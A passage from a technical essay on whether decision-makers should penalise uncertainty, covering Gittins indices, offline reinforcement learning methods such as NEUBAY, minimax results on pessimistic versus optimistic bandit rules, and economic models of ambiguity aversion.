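The agent explores when four plays remain, even without a bonus for uncertainty. Information is more valuable when more plays remain because the agent has more chances to use it.

### The Gittins index

The difficulty is the number of possible posteriors. *Multi-armed Bandit Models for the Optimal Design of Clinical Trials* (Villar, Bowden and Wason, 2015) gives a formula for the number of calculations needed when each of a series of patients receives one of several treatments. For three treatments and 100 patients, about 1.1 billion calculations are needed.

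In 1974, Gittins and Jones proved that the agent can calculate a number for each option separately and always choose the option with the highest number. The *Gittins index* of an option is the guaranteed reward that would make the agent indifferent between taking that reward and trying the option. The closed boxes have indices of 12 and 13, which gives the correct order. For the clinical trial, using the index reduces 1.1 billion calculations to 4,851, however many treatments there are.

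Villar and colleagues list the index for treatments whose success rate could initially be anything from 0 to 1, when each patient counts 1% less than the one before:

| Results so far | Average success rate under the posterior | Gittins index |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 0.870 |
| 1 success, 1 failure | 0.50 | 0.784 |
| 3 successes, 3 failures | 0.50 | 0.695 |
| 5 successes, 5 failures | 0.50 | 0.650 |
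| 5 successes, 2 failures | 0.67 | 0.818 |

The gap between the index and the average is an exploration bonus that shrinks as results come in. The prior and the length of the future determine its size, so nobody has to choose a β. The untried treatment even ranks above one that has worked for five of seven patients. According to *Gittins' theorem under uncertainty* (2019), Lattimore proved that the index also achieves the smallest possible order of regret, a standard that doesn't depend on believing the prior.

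The theorem applies only when trying one option reveals nothing about the others. It doesn't cover the diagnostic test that optimistic algorithms never select, because that test is valuable for what it reveals about two drugs. The full Bayes-adaptive calculation includes the value of this information, so it favours the test whenever that value exceeds the test's cost.

### Offline policies that keep learning

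Even a policy trained offline will observe what happens once it is in use. Ghosh, Ajay and colleagues (2022), in *Offline RL Policies Should be Trained to be Adaptive*, argue that training should prepare for this. Their objective is to choose the policy π that maximises

E[v_M(π)], averaged over models M drawn from the posterior given the data,

where v_M(π) is the return of π if M is the true environment. The agent doesn't know which M it is in, so it is in the position of someone who can observe only part of the state. Ghosh and colleagues call this an *epistemic POMDP*, after the standard name for decision problems with hidden information (partially observable Markov decision processes). The best policy generally depends on the history of the episode as well as the current state, since the history helps to identify M.

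They illustrate this with a room that has four doors, one of them unlocked. An image shows which one, but the agent has trained on few images and sometimes misreads a new one. After a misreading, a policy that considers only the current state keeps pushing the same locked door, since nothing in the state changes when the door fails to open. If the agent reads 60% of images correctly, this policy gets out 60% of the time, and making it more pessimistic would not help. A policy that remembers the failure can try another door and always gets out eventually.

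Ghosh and colleagues prove that the best fixed policy can fall far short of the best adaptive one. They also say that in most applications nobody can obtain an accurate posterior over environments. Their algorithm therefore substitutes an ensemble of value estimates, each trained conservatively, so its results do not show how well pure averaging works.

Caution during training may also limit what a policy learns afterwards. Ni, Jain and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Static Policies to Adaptive Priors in Offline Reinforcement Learning* that further training often reweights actions a policy already takes. If offline training has reduced a good action's probability to almost zero, the policy may not rediscover it.

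### How NEUBAY works

NEUBAY, the algorithm that Ni and colleagues compared with VIPO and other methods on D4RL, comes closer to pure averaging. The name stands for "neutral Bayesian". The method has four main steps:

1. Train 100 neural networks on the recorded data, each predicting the next state and reward. The ensemble stands in for the posterior, with equal weight on each network.
2. Pick a recorded moment, together with everything that had happened in the episode up to then, and pick one network at random.
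3. Simulate the rest of the episode with that network, stopping early if the ensemble disagrees more than it does anywhere in the recorded data.
4. Train the agent on a mixture of real and simulated episodes, with no penalty, and repeat.

The agent is a recurrent network, so it can remember earlier steps of the episode. Because each simulated episode uses a single model, the agent can learn to infer which model it is in and adapt. Many earlier methods switched models at every step, which would make this inference pointless.

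NEUBAY still measures ignorance, but uses the measurement to decide when to stop simulating. The agent pays nothing for approaching an uncertain region.

Ni and colleagues first tested the idea on a bandit with two arms. All the training data come from arm 0, which gives a reward on half of all plays. The models' estimates for arm 1 therefore vary about ten times as much as those for arm 0. With a large enough penalty, the agent chooses arm 0 on all 100 test plays, however good arm 1 is. An agent with no penalty tries arm 1 and then commits to whichever arm seems better.

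Suppose an agent tries arm 1 ten times and then settles on the better arm. If arm 1 pays 10% of the time, the agent earns 46 on average, while the penalised agent earns 50. If arm 1 pays 90% of the time, the agent earns 90 on average, and the penalised agent still earns 50. Ni and colleagues report the same pattern, with a small loss when the unseen arm is worse and a large gain when it is better. The data here are poor in that they may omit the best action, and a pessimistic agent can't make up for that.

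They also prove that a Bayesian policy can beat a worst-case policy by a definite margin in a constructed example of this kind. The proof that the worst-case policy does badly applies to any fixed policy estimated from the data, so it supports adapting to new evidence at least as much as it supports dropping the penalty.

### Why the simulations have to be long

Removing the penalty brings back overestimation. A short simulation of H steps ends with the agent's own estimate of everything that will happen afterwards, so the target for training is

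(discounted rewards over H steps) + γᴴ × (estimated value at the end).

Suppose the estimated value is too high by 50 and γ = 0.99. After 5 simulated steps, 47.5 of the error remains in the target, compared with 0.3 after 500 steps. MOPO typically simulates between 1 and 5 steps and relies on its penalty to control the error.

Small errors in the predicted states build up over long simulations. Ni and colleagues reduce this build-up with layer normalisation, which rescales the signals inside each network and so limits how far the predicted state can move in one step. In one of their tests without it, the predicted states diverged after about ten steps.

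With these measures, simulations commonly ran for 64 to 512 steps, and performance depended heavily on that length. When Ni and colleagues instead stopped simulations once disagreement reached the 90th percentile of that found in the data, the average score on D4RL's locomotion tasks fell from 80.1 to 22.5, and value estimates far exceeded actual performance.

### NEUBAY's results

On those tasks, NEUBAY scores about 10 points more than MOPO and nearly as much as VIPO, the best of the conservative methods:

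| Data | NEUBAY | VIPO |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 31.9 | 32.0 |
| Medium | 79.7 | 93.6 |
| Medium-replay | 94.0 | 95.1 |
| Medium-expert | 115.0 | 113.6 |
| All | 80.1 | 83.6 |

The whole gap between NEUBAY and VIPO comes from hopper's medium data, where NEUBAY scores 54.2 and VIPO 107.7. Over the other eleven datasets, NEUBAY averages 82.5 and VIPO 81.4. Adding an uncertainty penalty, as pessimistic methods do, raises NEUBAY's score on the hopper data to 105.8. Some of NEUBAY's scores also vary a lot between training runs. For example, its record score of 106.4 on walker2d's medium data has a standard deviation of 23.

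NEUBAY does worse on other benchmarks. It averages 64.7 on NeoRL, against 73.3 for VIPO. On Adroit, where a simulated hand manipulates objects, it scores 21.1, against 28.1 for the best conservative model-based method. On AntMaze, the scores are 28.8 and 64.9.

Across all 33 datasets, it has the highest average score on 7, although only 3 of these leads are statistically significant. Ni and colleagues also count how often it is among the best methods, allowing for chance differences:

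| Type of data | Datasets | NEUBAY among the best |
|---|---|---|
| Low quality | 11 | 5 |
| Medium quality, moderate coverage | 7 | 5 |
| Medium quality, narrow coverage | 15 | 3 |

Averaging's good results on poor data fit the bandit example. Its weak results on narrow data suggest that it works only when the models have learned enough for their average to be informative.

The benefit of memory varied across benchmarks. On D4RL locomotion, an agent that saw only the current state scored 75.8, compared with 80.1 for the agent with memory. On NeoRL, the agent without memory scored slightly higher, at 66.8 against 64.7. On the four AntMaze datasets where NEUBAY scored above zero, the agent without memory scored only 1.3, compared with 43.2 with memory. Adapting during the episode therefore matters a great deal in some tasks, but it doesn't explain NEUBAY's success in all of them.

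### When the prior is wrong

The guarantee against the optimiser's curse depends on the prior. Mudd, Friedberg and colleagues (2025) warn in *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* that Bayesian analysis is sensitive to the choice of prior, arguably most of all after selection.

The earlier example of ten familiar and a thousand unfamiliar options shows how this can go wrong. The best familiar option appeared to be worth about 1.5 and the best unfamiliar one about 8.7, with standard errors of 1 and 3. A prior with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 for every option shrinks these estimates to 0.77 and 0.87, so the optimiser still picks the unfamiliar option, whose true value is −1. If the prior mean for unfamiliar options is −1 instead, their best corrected estimate falls to −0.03 and the optimiser picks the familiar option.

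A Bayesian would reply that the second prior is more sensible wherever most changes to a working design make it worse. Penalties also need a well-chosen number. In the same example, β had to be below about −3.6 to give the right answer. Some decision theorists object to relying on any single prior when nothing supports it over the alternatives.

Estimating the prior from past cases reduces the problem. In a later version of the paper, Mudd, Zaidi and colleagues (2026) describe a method that does this for experiments at Meta and adjusts the shrinkage to each one. They report that it reduced bias and made the intervals more accurate, even when its assumptions were substantially wrong. But Meta has a large record of similar experiments, while an optimiser that proposes a new kind of protein has no such record for that kind.

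### Approximate posteriors and computing cost

An ensemble can also leave out a serious hazard. If an exact posterior gives the hazard a probability of 1%, there is a 37% chance that 100 independent draws all miss it, and a 95% chance that five draws do. An agent trained only on models that lack the hazard has no incentive to avoid it. Neural networks trained on the same data may share their mistakes, which would make an omission even more likely. On D4RL locomotion, NEUBAY's average score fell from 80.1 with 100 networks to 71.6 with 20 and 65.9 with 5.

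Penalties based on ensembles have a similar weakness, because models that share a mistake don't disagree about it. But a penalty can still deter an agent from leaving the data even when the models disagree for the wrong reasons, whereas averaging gives the agent no general reason to stay near the data. Ni and colleagues suspect that NEUBAY is weak on narrow datasets because its posteriors are poor, and suggest restoring the penalty where safety is critical.

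The amount of computation required is a more practical objection. *On Bayesian index policies for sequential resource allocation* (2016) reports that a version of the Gittins index for a fixed number of trials comes very close to the optimum but takes far more computation than simple confidence-bound rules. The computation is now manageable for common kinds of bandit, and *Practical Calculation of Gittins Indices for Multi-armed Bandits* (2019) provides free software for it. Exact calculation is still infeasible for a robot with many joints, so NEUBAY approximates both the posterior and the best response to it. On one representative dataset, each training run took about six hours for the models and 4.4 hours for the agent, with three runs sharing a single graphics processor.

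## Whether statistical theory favours pessimism

Jin and colleagues called pessimistic value iteration minimax optimal, but that alone does not settle whether an offline learner should be pessimistic. Xiao, Wu and colleagues (2021) proved in *On the Optimality of Batch Policy Optimization Algorithms* that neutral and optimistic rules are also minimax optimal with a fixed dataset, up to logarithmic factors.

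They study bandits, whose options statisticians call *arms*. Each arm x has n(x) recorded results with an average of f(x). The true values lie between 0 and 1, and in the examples below each result has a standard deviation of 1. The learner picks one arm and gets no further data. A *confidence-adjusted index algorithm* picks the arm with the highest

f(x) + α/√n(x).

This is the general formula with u(x) = 1/√n(x) and α in place of β. With k arms and B = √(2 ln(k/δ)), every true value lies within B/√n(x) of its average with probability at least 1 − δ. Setting α = −B gives the lower confidence bound, α = 0 the neutral rule and α = B the upper confidence bound. For 100 arms and δ = 0.05, B is 3.9.

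### The same worst case for every sign

Let n₁ be the count of the least-tried arm, n₂ the next smallest count, and so on. Xiao and colleagues prove that for any rule there are true values that make its average regret at least

c × max √(max(1, ln m)/nₘ),

where the outer maximum runs over m from 1 to k and c is a constant. This is never less than c/√n₁, so the least-tried arm limits what any rule can guarantee.

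Suppose one arm is known to be worth 0.5 and another, with 100 trials, is worth either 0.425 or 0.575. The second arm's average has a standard error of 0.1, so it often falls on the wrong side of 0.5. The best compromise is to pick the second arm when its average exceeds 0.5. This rule picks the worse arm 23% of the time and loses 0.017 on average. Further trials of the first arm would not help.

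For a suitable δ, every α between −B and B gives an average regret of at most

12 √(ln(k/δ)/n₁).

The proof does not use the sign of α. If all the confidence intervals hold, each arm's index is within 2B/√n₁ of its true value, because the estimate is off by at most one margin and α adds or subtracts at most another. At worst, the learner overrates the chosen arm and underrates the best arm by that amount each, so it loses at most 4B/√n₁. Xiao and colleagues note that α can even differ between arms, so a rule that chose a bonus or a penalty for each arm by coin toss would have the same guarantee.

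The signs make opposite mistakes. In the example above, adding or subtracting one standard error gives these average losses:

| True value of the uncertain arm | Pessimistic | Neutral | Optimistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.575 | 0.045 | 0.017 | 0.003 |
| 0.425 | 0.003 | 0.017 | 0.045 |

The neutral rule has the best worst case here, but minimax optimality up to a constant factor can allow differences of this size and much larger ones. If one arm has a single trial, every rule's worst-case average loss is between 0.15 and 1, so even a rule that ignores the data is minimax optimal up to a constant factor. Xiao and colleagues conclude that the criterion is too weak to justify choosing one sign over the other. Their result therefore removes one argument for pessimism but does not provide an argument against it.

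### Why the two optimality results are compatible

Xiao and colleagues fix the number of times each arm was tried and let any arm be the best. The worst problems are then those where the least-tried arm is either the best or easily mistaken for the best, and every rule does badly on some of these problems.

The lower bound of Jin and colleagues takes the worst case over datasets as well as environments, and it measures the loss relative to the uncertainty along the best policy's path. A loss of 0.1 counts for little if the best action was tried once and for a lot if it was tried 10,000 times. The worst case therefore depends much more on problems with good data on the best action, and pessimism does well on those.

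Rashidinejad, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *Bridging Offline Reinforcement Learning and Imitation Learning*, restrict the set of problems directly by requiring the best arm to supply at least a share 1/C of the data, where C is at least 1. Yin and colleagues describe this kind of assumption, coverage of a single best policy, as arguably the weakest that allows accurate learning of the optimal value. Sentenac, Lee and Szepesvari (2025), in *Balancing optimism and pessimism in offline-to-online learning*, explain that this work is consistent with the results of Xiao and colleagues (2021) because Rashidinejad and colleagues fix C in the worst-case analysis and Xiao and colleagues do not. Szepesvari was also an author of the paper by Xiao and colleagues.

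Under this restriction, the signs do perform differently. Even when the best arm supplies 91% of the data, for any number of results from 500 upwards there are problems on which the neutral rule loses almost 0.3 on average, because some rarely tried arm scores well by chance. With N results, the pessimistic rule loses at most about √(C/N), ignoring logarithmic factors. When C is 2 or more, no rule can improve on that rate.

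When the best arm supplies more than half of the data, however, a simpler rule beats pessimism. The learner picks the arm that appears most often and ignores the results. If the best arm's share is two thirds, this rule loses at most 0.003 on average with 100 results. That bound shrinks exponentially as the dataset grows, while the bound for pessimism shrinks only as 1/√N. A larger penalty makes pessimism behave more like this rule, but Rashidinejad and colleagues prove that no single penalty size is optimal both in this case and when coverage is poorer.

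Pessimism regains its advantage when the right action depends on the situation. Suppose 10% of patients are of a rare type, and each type's best treatment need only appear in the records two thirds as often as it would if every patient received the best treatment. The right treatment for the rare type might then make up 7% of all records and a wrong treatment for the same type 33%, so copying the most common choice would fail for those patients. Rashidinejad and colleagues prove that with two or more situations and one decision in each, pessimism achieves the best possible rate for every C, up to logarithmic factors, without knowing C. They prove almost the same for sequences of decisions, but leave a gap for datasets just short of expert quality.

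### When the data cover only the good arms, or only the bad ones

Xiao and colleagues describe a bandit with a group of good arms and a group of bad ones, where the data cover only some arms well. Suppose two arms are worth 0.8 and two are worth 0.2, and one pair has 10,000 trials per arm while the other has one. With δ = 0.05, the margin is 0.03 for an arm tried 10,000 times and 2.96 for an arm tried once.

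If the good arms are the well-tried ones, their lower bounds are about 0.77 and those of the bad arms average −2.76, so the pessimist picks a good arm. The bad arms' upper bounds average 3.16, against 0.83 for the good arms, so the optimist picks a bad one. If the bad arms are the well-tried ones, the pessimist picks a bad arm and the optimist a good one. The average losses are:

| Well-tried arms | Pessimistic | Neutral | Optimistic |
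|---|---|---|---|
| The two good arms | 0.00 | 0.28 | 0.60 |
| The two bad arms | 0.59 | 0.05 | 0.00 |

The neutral rule would be best for someone who considered both datasets equally likely. The case for pessimism is that they usually aren't. Doctors and drivers, for example, mostly choose actions they expect to work, so their records tend to cover good options. This reasoning would not apply to a log of crashes or failed experiments.

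The general bounds show what each rule needs. The pessimist's bound has essentially the same form as the one from Buckman and colleagues, so one good arm with plenty of data is enough to make it small. For the optimist, Xiao and colleagues prove

regret ≤ min [gap(x) + max 2B/√n(y)] + δ,

where gap(x) is how much worse x is than the best arm, the minimum runs over all arms x, and the maximum runs over the arms y that are worse than x. The optimist needs plenty of data on every arm that is worse than some good arm, so that none of them can look better than it is. The corresponding bound for the neutral rule is small only when both conditions hold for the same good arm.

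### How often pessimism has the better bound

The optimist's condition is harder to meet, and Proposition 1 of Xiao and colleagues puts a number on this. Suppose the k arms all have different values. Choose m of them at random to have unlimited data and give the others one trial each. The pessimist then has a smaller regret bound than the optimist with probability at least

1 − m!(k − m)!/k!.

The exception is when the well-tried arms are exactly the m worst. With two arms, one of them well tried, the probability is at least 50%. With ten arms, five of them well tried, it is 99.6%.

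Xiao and colleagues checked the comparison with simulations, since a smaller bound need not mean a smaller loss. In the first set, the true values of 100 arms were spread evenly between 0 and 1, and each rule ran 500 times on each dataset. Pessimism did best when 30% of the data came from the best arm, and also when 30% came from the tenth best. Optimism did best when the best arm supplied only 0.01% of the data, and also when each of the ten best arms supplied only 0.01%. The datasets were built to show that both kinds of problem exist, so the results don't measure how common each kind is.

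Another set of simulations measured how often pessimism did best. A random half or quarter of the arms had 100 trials each. With two arms, pessimism and optimism each did best on half of the problems, but as the number of arms grew, pessimism's share quickly approached 100%.

Random coverage of half the arms favours pessimism, because at least one of the fifty well-tried arms is almost certainly close to the best. If only one of the 100 evenly spaced arms is well tried, Proposition 1 still gives the pessimist the better bound at least 99% of the time. But the pessimist nearly always picks that arm, whose value is 0.5 on average, while the optimist picks whichever other arm had the highest single result, and that arm's value is about 0.7 on average. The optimist therefore does better in about 70% of these datasets. The bounds don't reflect this because the optimist's bound allows for the worst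 of the poorly tried arms, even though a high result is some evidence of a high value.

### Why no rule is best on every problem

For online learning, the logarithmic lower bound of Lai and Robbins gives each problem its own benchmark, which some algorithms meet on every problem. Xiao and colleagues tried to define a similar benchmark offline. Their benchmark for each problem is the lowest regret achieved by any rule whose worst-case regret is within a constant factor of the best possible. A rule would be *instance optimal* if its regret stayed within a constant factor of this benchmark on every problem.

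They prove that no such rule exists. Suppose two arms differ in value by 0.3 and have 100 trials each, so each average has a standard error of 0.1. The neutral rule picks the worse arm 1.7% of the time. A rule that adds 0.1 to the first arm's average errs 0.23% of the time if the first arm is better, but 7.9% of the time if the second is. When the first arm is better, the neutral rule therefore errs about seven times as often as the biased one. With 400 trials each and a bias of 0.05, again one standard error, it errs about thirty times as often.

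The ratio keeps growing with more data, and a rule with the opposite bias does just as well on the mirror-image problem. To stay within a constant factor of the benchmark, a single rule would have to match each biased rule on the problem that favours it. The Neyman–Pearson lemma, a standard result about telling two hypotheses apart, shows that no rule has a better worst case across such a pair than the neutral rule, yet the neutral rule falls arbitrarily far behind the benchmark on both problems.

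Online, a learner biased towards one arm would keep losing in problems where that arm is worse, so the benchmark of Lai and Robbins excludes it. Offline, a rule's bias towards one arm can shrink as fast as the standard error, and its worst case then stays within a constant factor of the best possible. Pessimism is a bias of this kind towards the arm with more data, and optimism is one towards the arm with less.

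The impossibility result depends partly on how tolerant the benchmark is. The proof requires a factor greater than 2/c, and Xiao and colleagues derive c = 1/13 for the least-tried arm, so a rule can meet the benchmark even if its worst case is more than 26 times the best possible. A stricter benchmark would exclude many of the biased rules, but a stricter theorem might then also need to distinguish the neutral rule from the others by its constant.

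### Weighting problems by their difficulty

To recover a reason for preferring pessimism, Xiao and colleagues divide the regret on each problem by a measure of its difficulty. They measure difficulty by the error a good statistician would make in estimating the best arm's value if told which arm is best. This error is within constant factors of 1/√n, where n is the number of times the best arm was sampled. A rule does well on the *weighted-minimax* criterion if its largest ratio of regret to difficulty across problems is small.

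For pessimism, this ratio never exceeds a constant times the square root of the logarithm of the dataset's size, for a given number of arms. For the neutral and optimistic rules it has no limit. The proof uses two arms whose values differ by 0.1, where the worse one has a single trial. The table shows the ratio in that problem, and in its reverse, when the other arm has 10,000 trials, B is 3.26 and the difficulty is exactly 1/√n:

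| Trials of the best arm | Difficulty | Pessimistic | Neutral | Optimistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.01 | <0.01 | 4.6 | 10 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.05 | <0.01 |

The pessimist and the optimist have the same worst loss, 0.1, before each loss is divided by the problem's difficulty. Dividing makes the pessimist's failure look minor because it happens on a problem that counts as difficult.

An independent reason to adjust for difficulty is that it seems unfair to penalise a rule for missing what the data could not reveal. But this criterion measures difficulty by how hard it is to estimate the best arm's value, which is a different task from identifying the best arm. If the data show that every other arm is poor, a learner can find the best arm by elimination with almost no idea of its value. An optimistic rule does this when the well-tried arms are the bad ones, even though the problem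 is difficult by this criterion.

One can also reverse the criterion by defining difficulty as the largest standard error among the arms that are *not* the best. The optimistic bound above then keeps the optimist's ratio small on every problem, up to logarithmic factors, while the pessimist's ratio has no limit. In the two-arm example, the worst ratios become 10 for the pessimist and 0.1 for the optimist. Statistical theory alone gives no reason to choose the original weighting over the reverse.

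Xiao and colleagues started from a known property of pessimism, that its loss is at most twice the margin of error on the best arm, and built the criterion around it. They present the result as a characterisation of pessimism, which helps the learner when the data are informative about the best arm's value. On this reading, the theorem is useful because it replaces a general claim of optimality with a condition that someone can consider for a particular dataset.

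### Comparison with the policy already in use

Sentenac and colleagues propose a criterion with a clearer practical motive. A hospital that replaces its current treatment policy wants the new one to be at least as good, so they measure regret against the behaviour policy as well as against the best arm. For a single choice, ignoring logarithms, their bounds on this regret are

1/√n₁ for the optimist and (sum of √n(x))/N for the pessimist.

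If one arm has 10,000 trials and the other has one, the bounds are 1 and 0.01. If each arm has 5,000 trials, both bounds are 0.014. Pessimism therefore has the better guarantee whenever the data are uneven, whichever arm is best.

This criterion cannot settle the question by itself either, because a learner that copies the old policy has no regret against it. Pessimism becomes attractive when the learner must do no worse than current practice and should also improve on it if the data allow. Chen and colleagues still teach the lower confidence bound as the standard offline method in their 2026 monograph, using an example in which the better of two arms has all but one of the trials. They explain that the method works there partly because it relies on the preference implicit in the data.

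The argument also depends on the learner making only one or a few choices. Sentenac and colleagues prove that when the number of further choices greatly exceeds the size of the dataset, the optimistic rule has better guarantees on both measures. Their algorithm, OTO, switches between the two rules. It picks the arm with the highest upper bound when it can take that risk without its reward falling far below a safe estimate of what the pessimistic rule would get, and otherwise picks the arm with the highest lower bound. They prove that at any point OTO does nearly as well as the better of the two rules, even if the number of choices isn't known in advance.

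### The average case

Worst-case analysis treats the data as random and the true values as fixed, while Bayesian analysis fixes the data and averages over the true values. This changes the conclusion about pessimism. In *Bayesian Regret Minimization in Offline Bandits*, Petrik, Tennenholtz and Ghavamzadeh (2023) argue that penalising uncertainty is the wrong way to reduce regret in the Bayesian setting.

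In a two-arm version of an example from Petrik and colleagues, one arm is certainly worth 0, and the other's value has a posterior mean of 2.9 and a standard deviation of 1. A pessimist who subtracts three standard deviations scores the uncertain arm at −0.1 and picks the certain one. That choice gives up 2.9 on average and has a 10% chance of giving up more than 4.2. A neutral chooser picks the arm with the higher mean, which has a 99.8% chance of being the better arm and so of causing no regret. Petrik and colleagues point out that an uncertain arm can also be much better than expected, so avoiding it can cause regret.

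In their simulations, the neutral rule clearly outperformed an existing pessimistic algorithm, whose penalty grows with the number of features and reaches 24 standard deviations at 50 features and 90% confidence. They report that no size of penalty they tried did better than the neutral rule, which suggests that the problem was not only an excessive penalty. Their own algorithm did better still by choosing at random between arms, which hedges against large regret. *On-Policy and Off-Policy Learning for Large Action Spaces* (2026) also reports that a neutral policy beat a pessimistic one when performance was averaged over problems drawn from the prior.

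The result for average performance follows from the set-up, because no penalty can improve on choosing the arm with the highest posterior mean if the prior is right. Both sets of simulations drew their problems from the learner's own prior, so they do not show what happens when the prior is wrong. The neutral rule in these studies ranks arms by posterior mean, whereas the one Xiao and colleagues analyse uses raw averages, without shrinkage.

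Petrik and colleagues accept that a penalty is right for a different goal, maximising the reward achieved at a chosen level of confidence. If each arm's posterior is normal, the best choice is the arm with the highest lower confidence bound. At 90% confidence, the learner subtracts 1.28 standard deviations from each arm's mean, however many arms there are. The uncertain arm in the example then scores 1.6 and beats the certain one, so even this cautious goal requires a much smaller penalty than the worst-case theorems use.

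## Whether aversion to ignorance is rational

Someone might also penalise uncertainty because they dislike ignorance itself. Can it be rational to prefer one of two bets with the same prize and expected value only because its odds are better known? Economists call this preference *ambiguity aversion*.

### Ellsberg's urn

Ellsberg (1961), in *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms*, describes an urn with 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. Someone will draw one ball at random. You first choose between winning $100 if it is red and winning $100 if it is black. You then choose between winning $100 if it is red or yellow and winning $100 if it is black or yellow.

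People very often choose red in the first pair and "black or yellow" in the second. Both times they take the bet whose odds they know, 30 in 90 and 60 in 90. No set of probabilities fits both choices. Preferring red to black implies that they think red is more likely. Yellow wins with either bet in the second pair, so preferring "black or yellow" to "red or yellow" implies that they think black is more likely.

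Leonard Savage had proved in 1954 that anyone whose choices satisfy a short list of axioms acts as if maximising expected utility under a single probability distribution. The choices above break his second axiom, the *sure-thing principle*. It requires that if two options pay the same in some event, the size of that payment does not affect the choice between them. The second pair of bets is the first pair with $100 for yellow added to both bets, so under the axiom the preference should stay the same, but it reverses.

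Many people will even pay for known odds, and still prefer red to yellow after someone removes one of the red balls. Ellsberg collected these answers informally, not in a controlled experiment. He found that a number of reasonable people, including Savage, kept their choices after seeing that they conflicted with the axioms. Since they persisted, their choices were probably not simple slips, but they could still be mistaken.

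### Four rules for unknown odds

The statistician Abraham Wald's *maximin* rule uses no probabilities at all. It picks the option x with the best worst outcome,

max over x of min over s of v(x, s),

where s is the unknown state of the world. The motivation is to treat the decision as a game against an opponent who chooses s. Ellsberg points out that this does not explain the usual choices. All four bets can pay nothing, so a maximiner is indifferent between them. The rule also ignores the 30 balls known to be red.

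Ellsberg's own rule gives each option the score

ρ × (best estimate) + (1 − ρ) × (lowest reasonable estimate),

where both estimates are expected payoffs and ρ is the person's confidence in the best estimate. This equals the best estimate minus (1 − ρ) times the gap between the two. It is therefore the general formula with that gap as u(x) and β = −(1 − ρ).

Gilboa and Schmeidler (1989), in *Maxmin expected utility*, drop the best estimate and keep a set C of probability distributions. An option's value is

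V(x) = min over P in C of E_P[utility of x].

Gilboa and Schmeidler derive this rule from axioms. The usual independence axiom requires that mixing two options with the same third option never changes their ranking. They require this only when the third option has a constant payoff, because a varying one can act as a hedge. For example, a bet on black or a bet on yellow might have no chance of winning, but tossing a fair coin to choose between them gives exactly a one-in-three chance. Someone free to toss that coin has no reason to pay extra for red.

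The *smooth* model comes from Klibanoff, Marinacci and Mukerji (2005), in *A Smooth Model of Decision Making under Ambiguity*. Its formula is

V(x) = E_μ[φ(E_π[utility of x])].

Each π is a candidate model of the odds, μ gives the probability of each model, and φ is an increasing function. μ is meant to capture how much ambiguity a person perceives, and φ the person's attitude towards it. If φ is a straight line, the person averages over the models. If it is concave, a bad model lowers the score by more than an equally good one raises it, and if it is convex, the person seeks ambiguity. *Model and Predictive Uncertainty* (Denti and Pomatto, 2022) gives axioms for this model of choice and studies the case where the person believes that data could reveal the true π. In that case, the ambiguity is epistemic uncertainty in the sense used for learned objectives.

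The table gives the values of the four bets in dollars, treating money as utility. For Ellsberg's rule, ρ is 1/4. For the smooth model, the 60 balls are equally likely to be all black or all yellow, and φ is the square root.

| Bet | Neutral | Maximin | Maxmin expected utility | Ellsberg's rule | Smooth model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 33 | 0 | 33 | 33 | 33 |
| Black | 33 | 0 | 0 | 8 | 17 |
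| Red or yellow | 67 | 0 | 33 | 42 | 62 |
| Black or yellow | 67 | 0 | 67 | 67 | 67 |

The last three columns all reproduce the usual choices.

### From a worst case to a penalty

The economists Lars Hansen and Thomas Sargent proposed *multiplier preferences*, in which an imaginary opponent may replace the decision-maker's belief P with any other distribution Q, but must pay λ for each unit of KL divergence between them. The option's value is

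min over Q of { E_Q[v(x)] + λ KL(Q‖P) }.

Suppose P is normal, with mean f(x) and standard deviation u(x). The penalty then follows in three steps:

1. If the opponent lowers the mean by d and leaves the spread alone, the divergence is d²/(2u²).
2. The opponent therefore minimises f − d + λd²/(2u²), and the best choice is d = u²/λ.
3. Substituting this gives f − u²/λ + u²/(2λ), which equals f − u²/(2λ).

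Changing the shape of the distribution would not help the opponent. For any belief P, the minimum is −λ ln E_P[exp(−v/λ)]. When P is normal, this is again f − u²/(2λ).

This is the mean minus the variance divided by 2λ. In the first example, options A, B and C had estimates of 5.0, 5.5 and 5.2 and standard errors of 0.2, 1.0 and 2.0. At λ = 1 they score 4.98, 5.00 and 3.20, so B narrowly wins. At λ = 0.5 they score 4.96, 4.50 and 1.20, and A wins.

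Putting a fixed limit on the divergence, instead of a penalty, makes the reduction in the score proportional to the standard deviation u. If the divergence cannot exceed κ, the opponent lowers the mean by √(2κ) u, so the score is a lower confidence bound with β = −√(2κ). Setting β = −1 corresponds to κ = 0.5. The value needed with ten familiar and a thousand unfamiliar options, β = −3.6, corresponds to κ of about 6.5.

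The same algebra gives the optimistic objective f + u²/(2λ) if we assume an imaginary helper who raises the mean under the same penalty. The minus sign comes from assuming an opponent, so the derivation cannot justify that sign.

The formula also depends on the belief being normally distributed. Suppose two equally likely models both value option X at 1, but one values option Y at 2 and the other values it at 10. Y has a mean of 6 and a standard deviation of 4, so with β = −1.5 it scores 0 and loses to X, which scores 1, although both models rate Y higher. Gilboa, Maccheroni and colleagues (2009), in *Objective and Subjective Rationality in a Multiple Prior Model*, call a choice objectively rational when it is at least as good as the alternative under every model in the set. Only choosing Y meets that standard. Maxmin expected utility and the exact multiplier formula both choose Y, so the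 mistake here comes from using only the mean and standard deviation, not from ambiguity aversion.

*Aversion to ambiguity and model misspecification in dynamic stochastic environments* (Hansen and Miao, 2018) covers both doubt about which model is right and concern that the models are misspecified. An ensemble's disagreement measures only the first.

### Changing plans and refusing information

In *The Subjective Approach to Ambiguity* (2008), which appeared in 2009 as *The Ambiguity Aversion Literature*, Al-Najjar and Weinstein argue against the rationality of aversion to ignorance. Their examples add a second decision to the urn problem.

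Suppose someone with maxmin preferences is offered a free bet that pays $100 if the ball is red or yellow. They can instead pay $1 to win $100 if the ball is yellow. If it is not yellow, they are told so and can then bet on red or black for the same prize. They plan to pay and then bet on black, because they value "black or yellow" at $67 and "red or yellow" at only $33. When they learn that the ball is not yellow, they update every model by Bayes' rule, which puts the chance of red between 1/3 and 1 and the chance of black between 0 and 2/3. Red now has the better worst case, so they switch to red. Whatever colour comes up, they end up $1 worse off than if they had taken the free bet.

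Al-Najjar and Weinstein consider several ways out and object to each:

- *Foreseeing the switch.* The person can avoid it by choosing between the two bets without hearing whether the ball is yellow. Not hearing is worth up to $33 to this person, so someone who dislikes ignorance will pay to stay ignorant.
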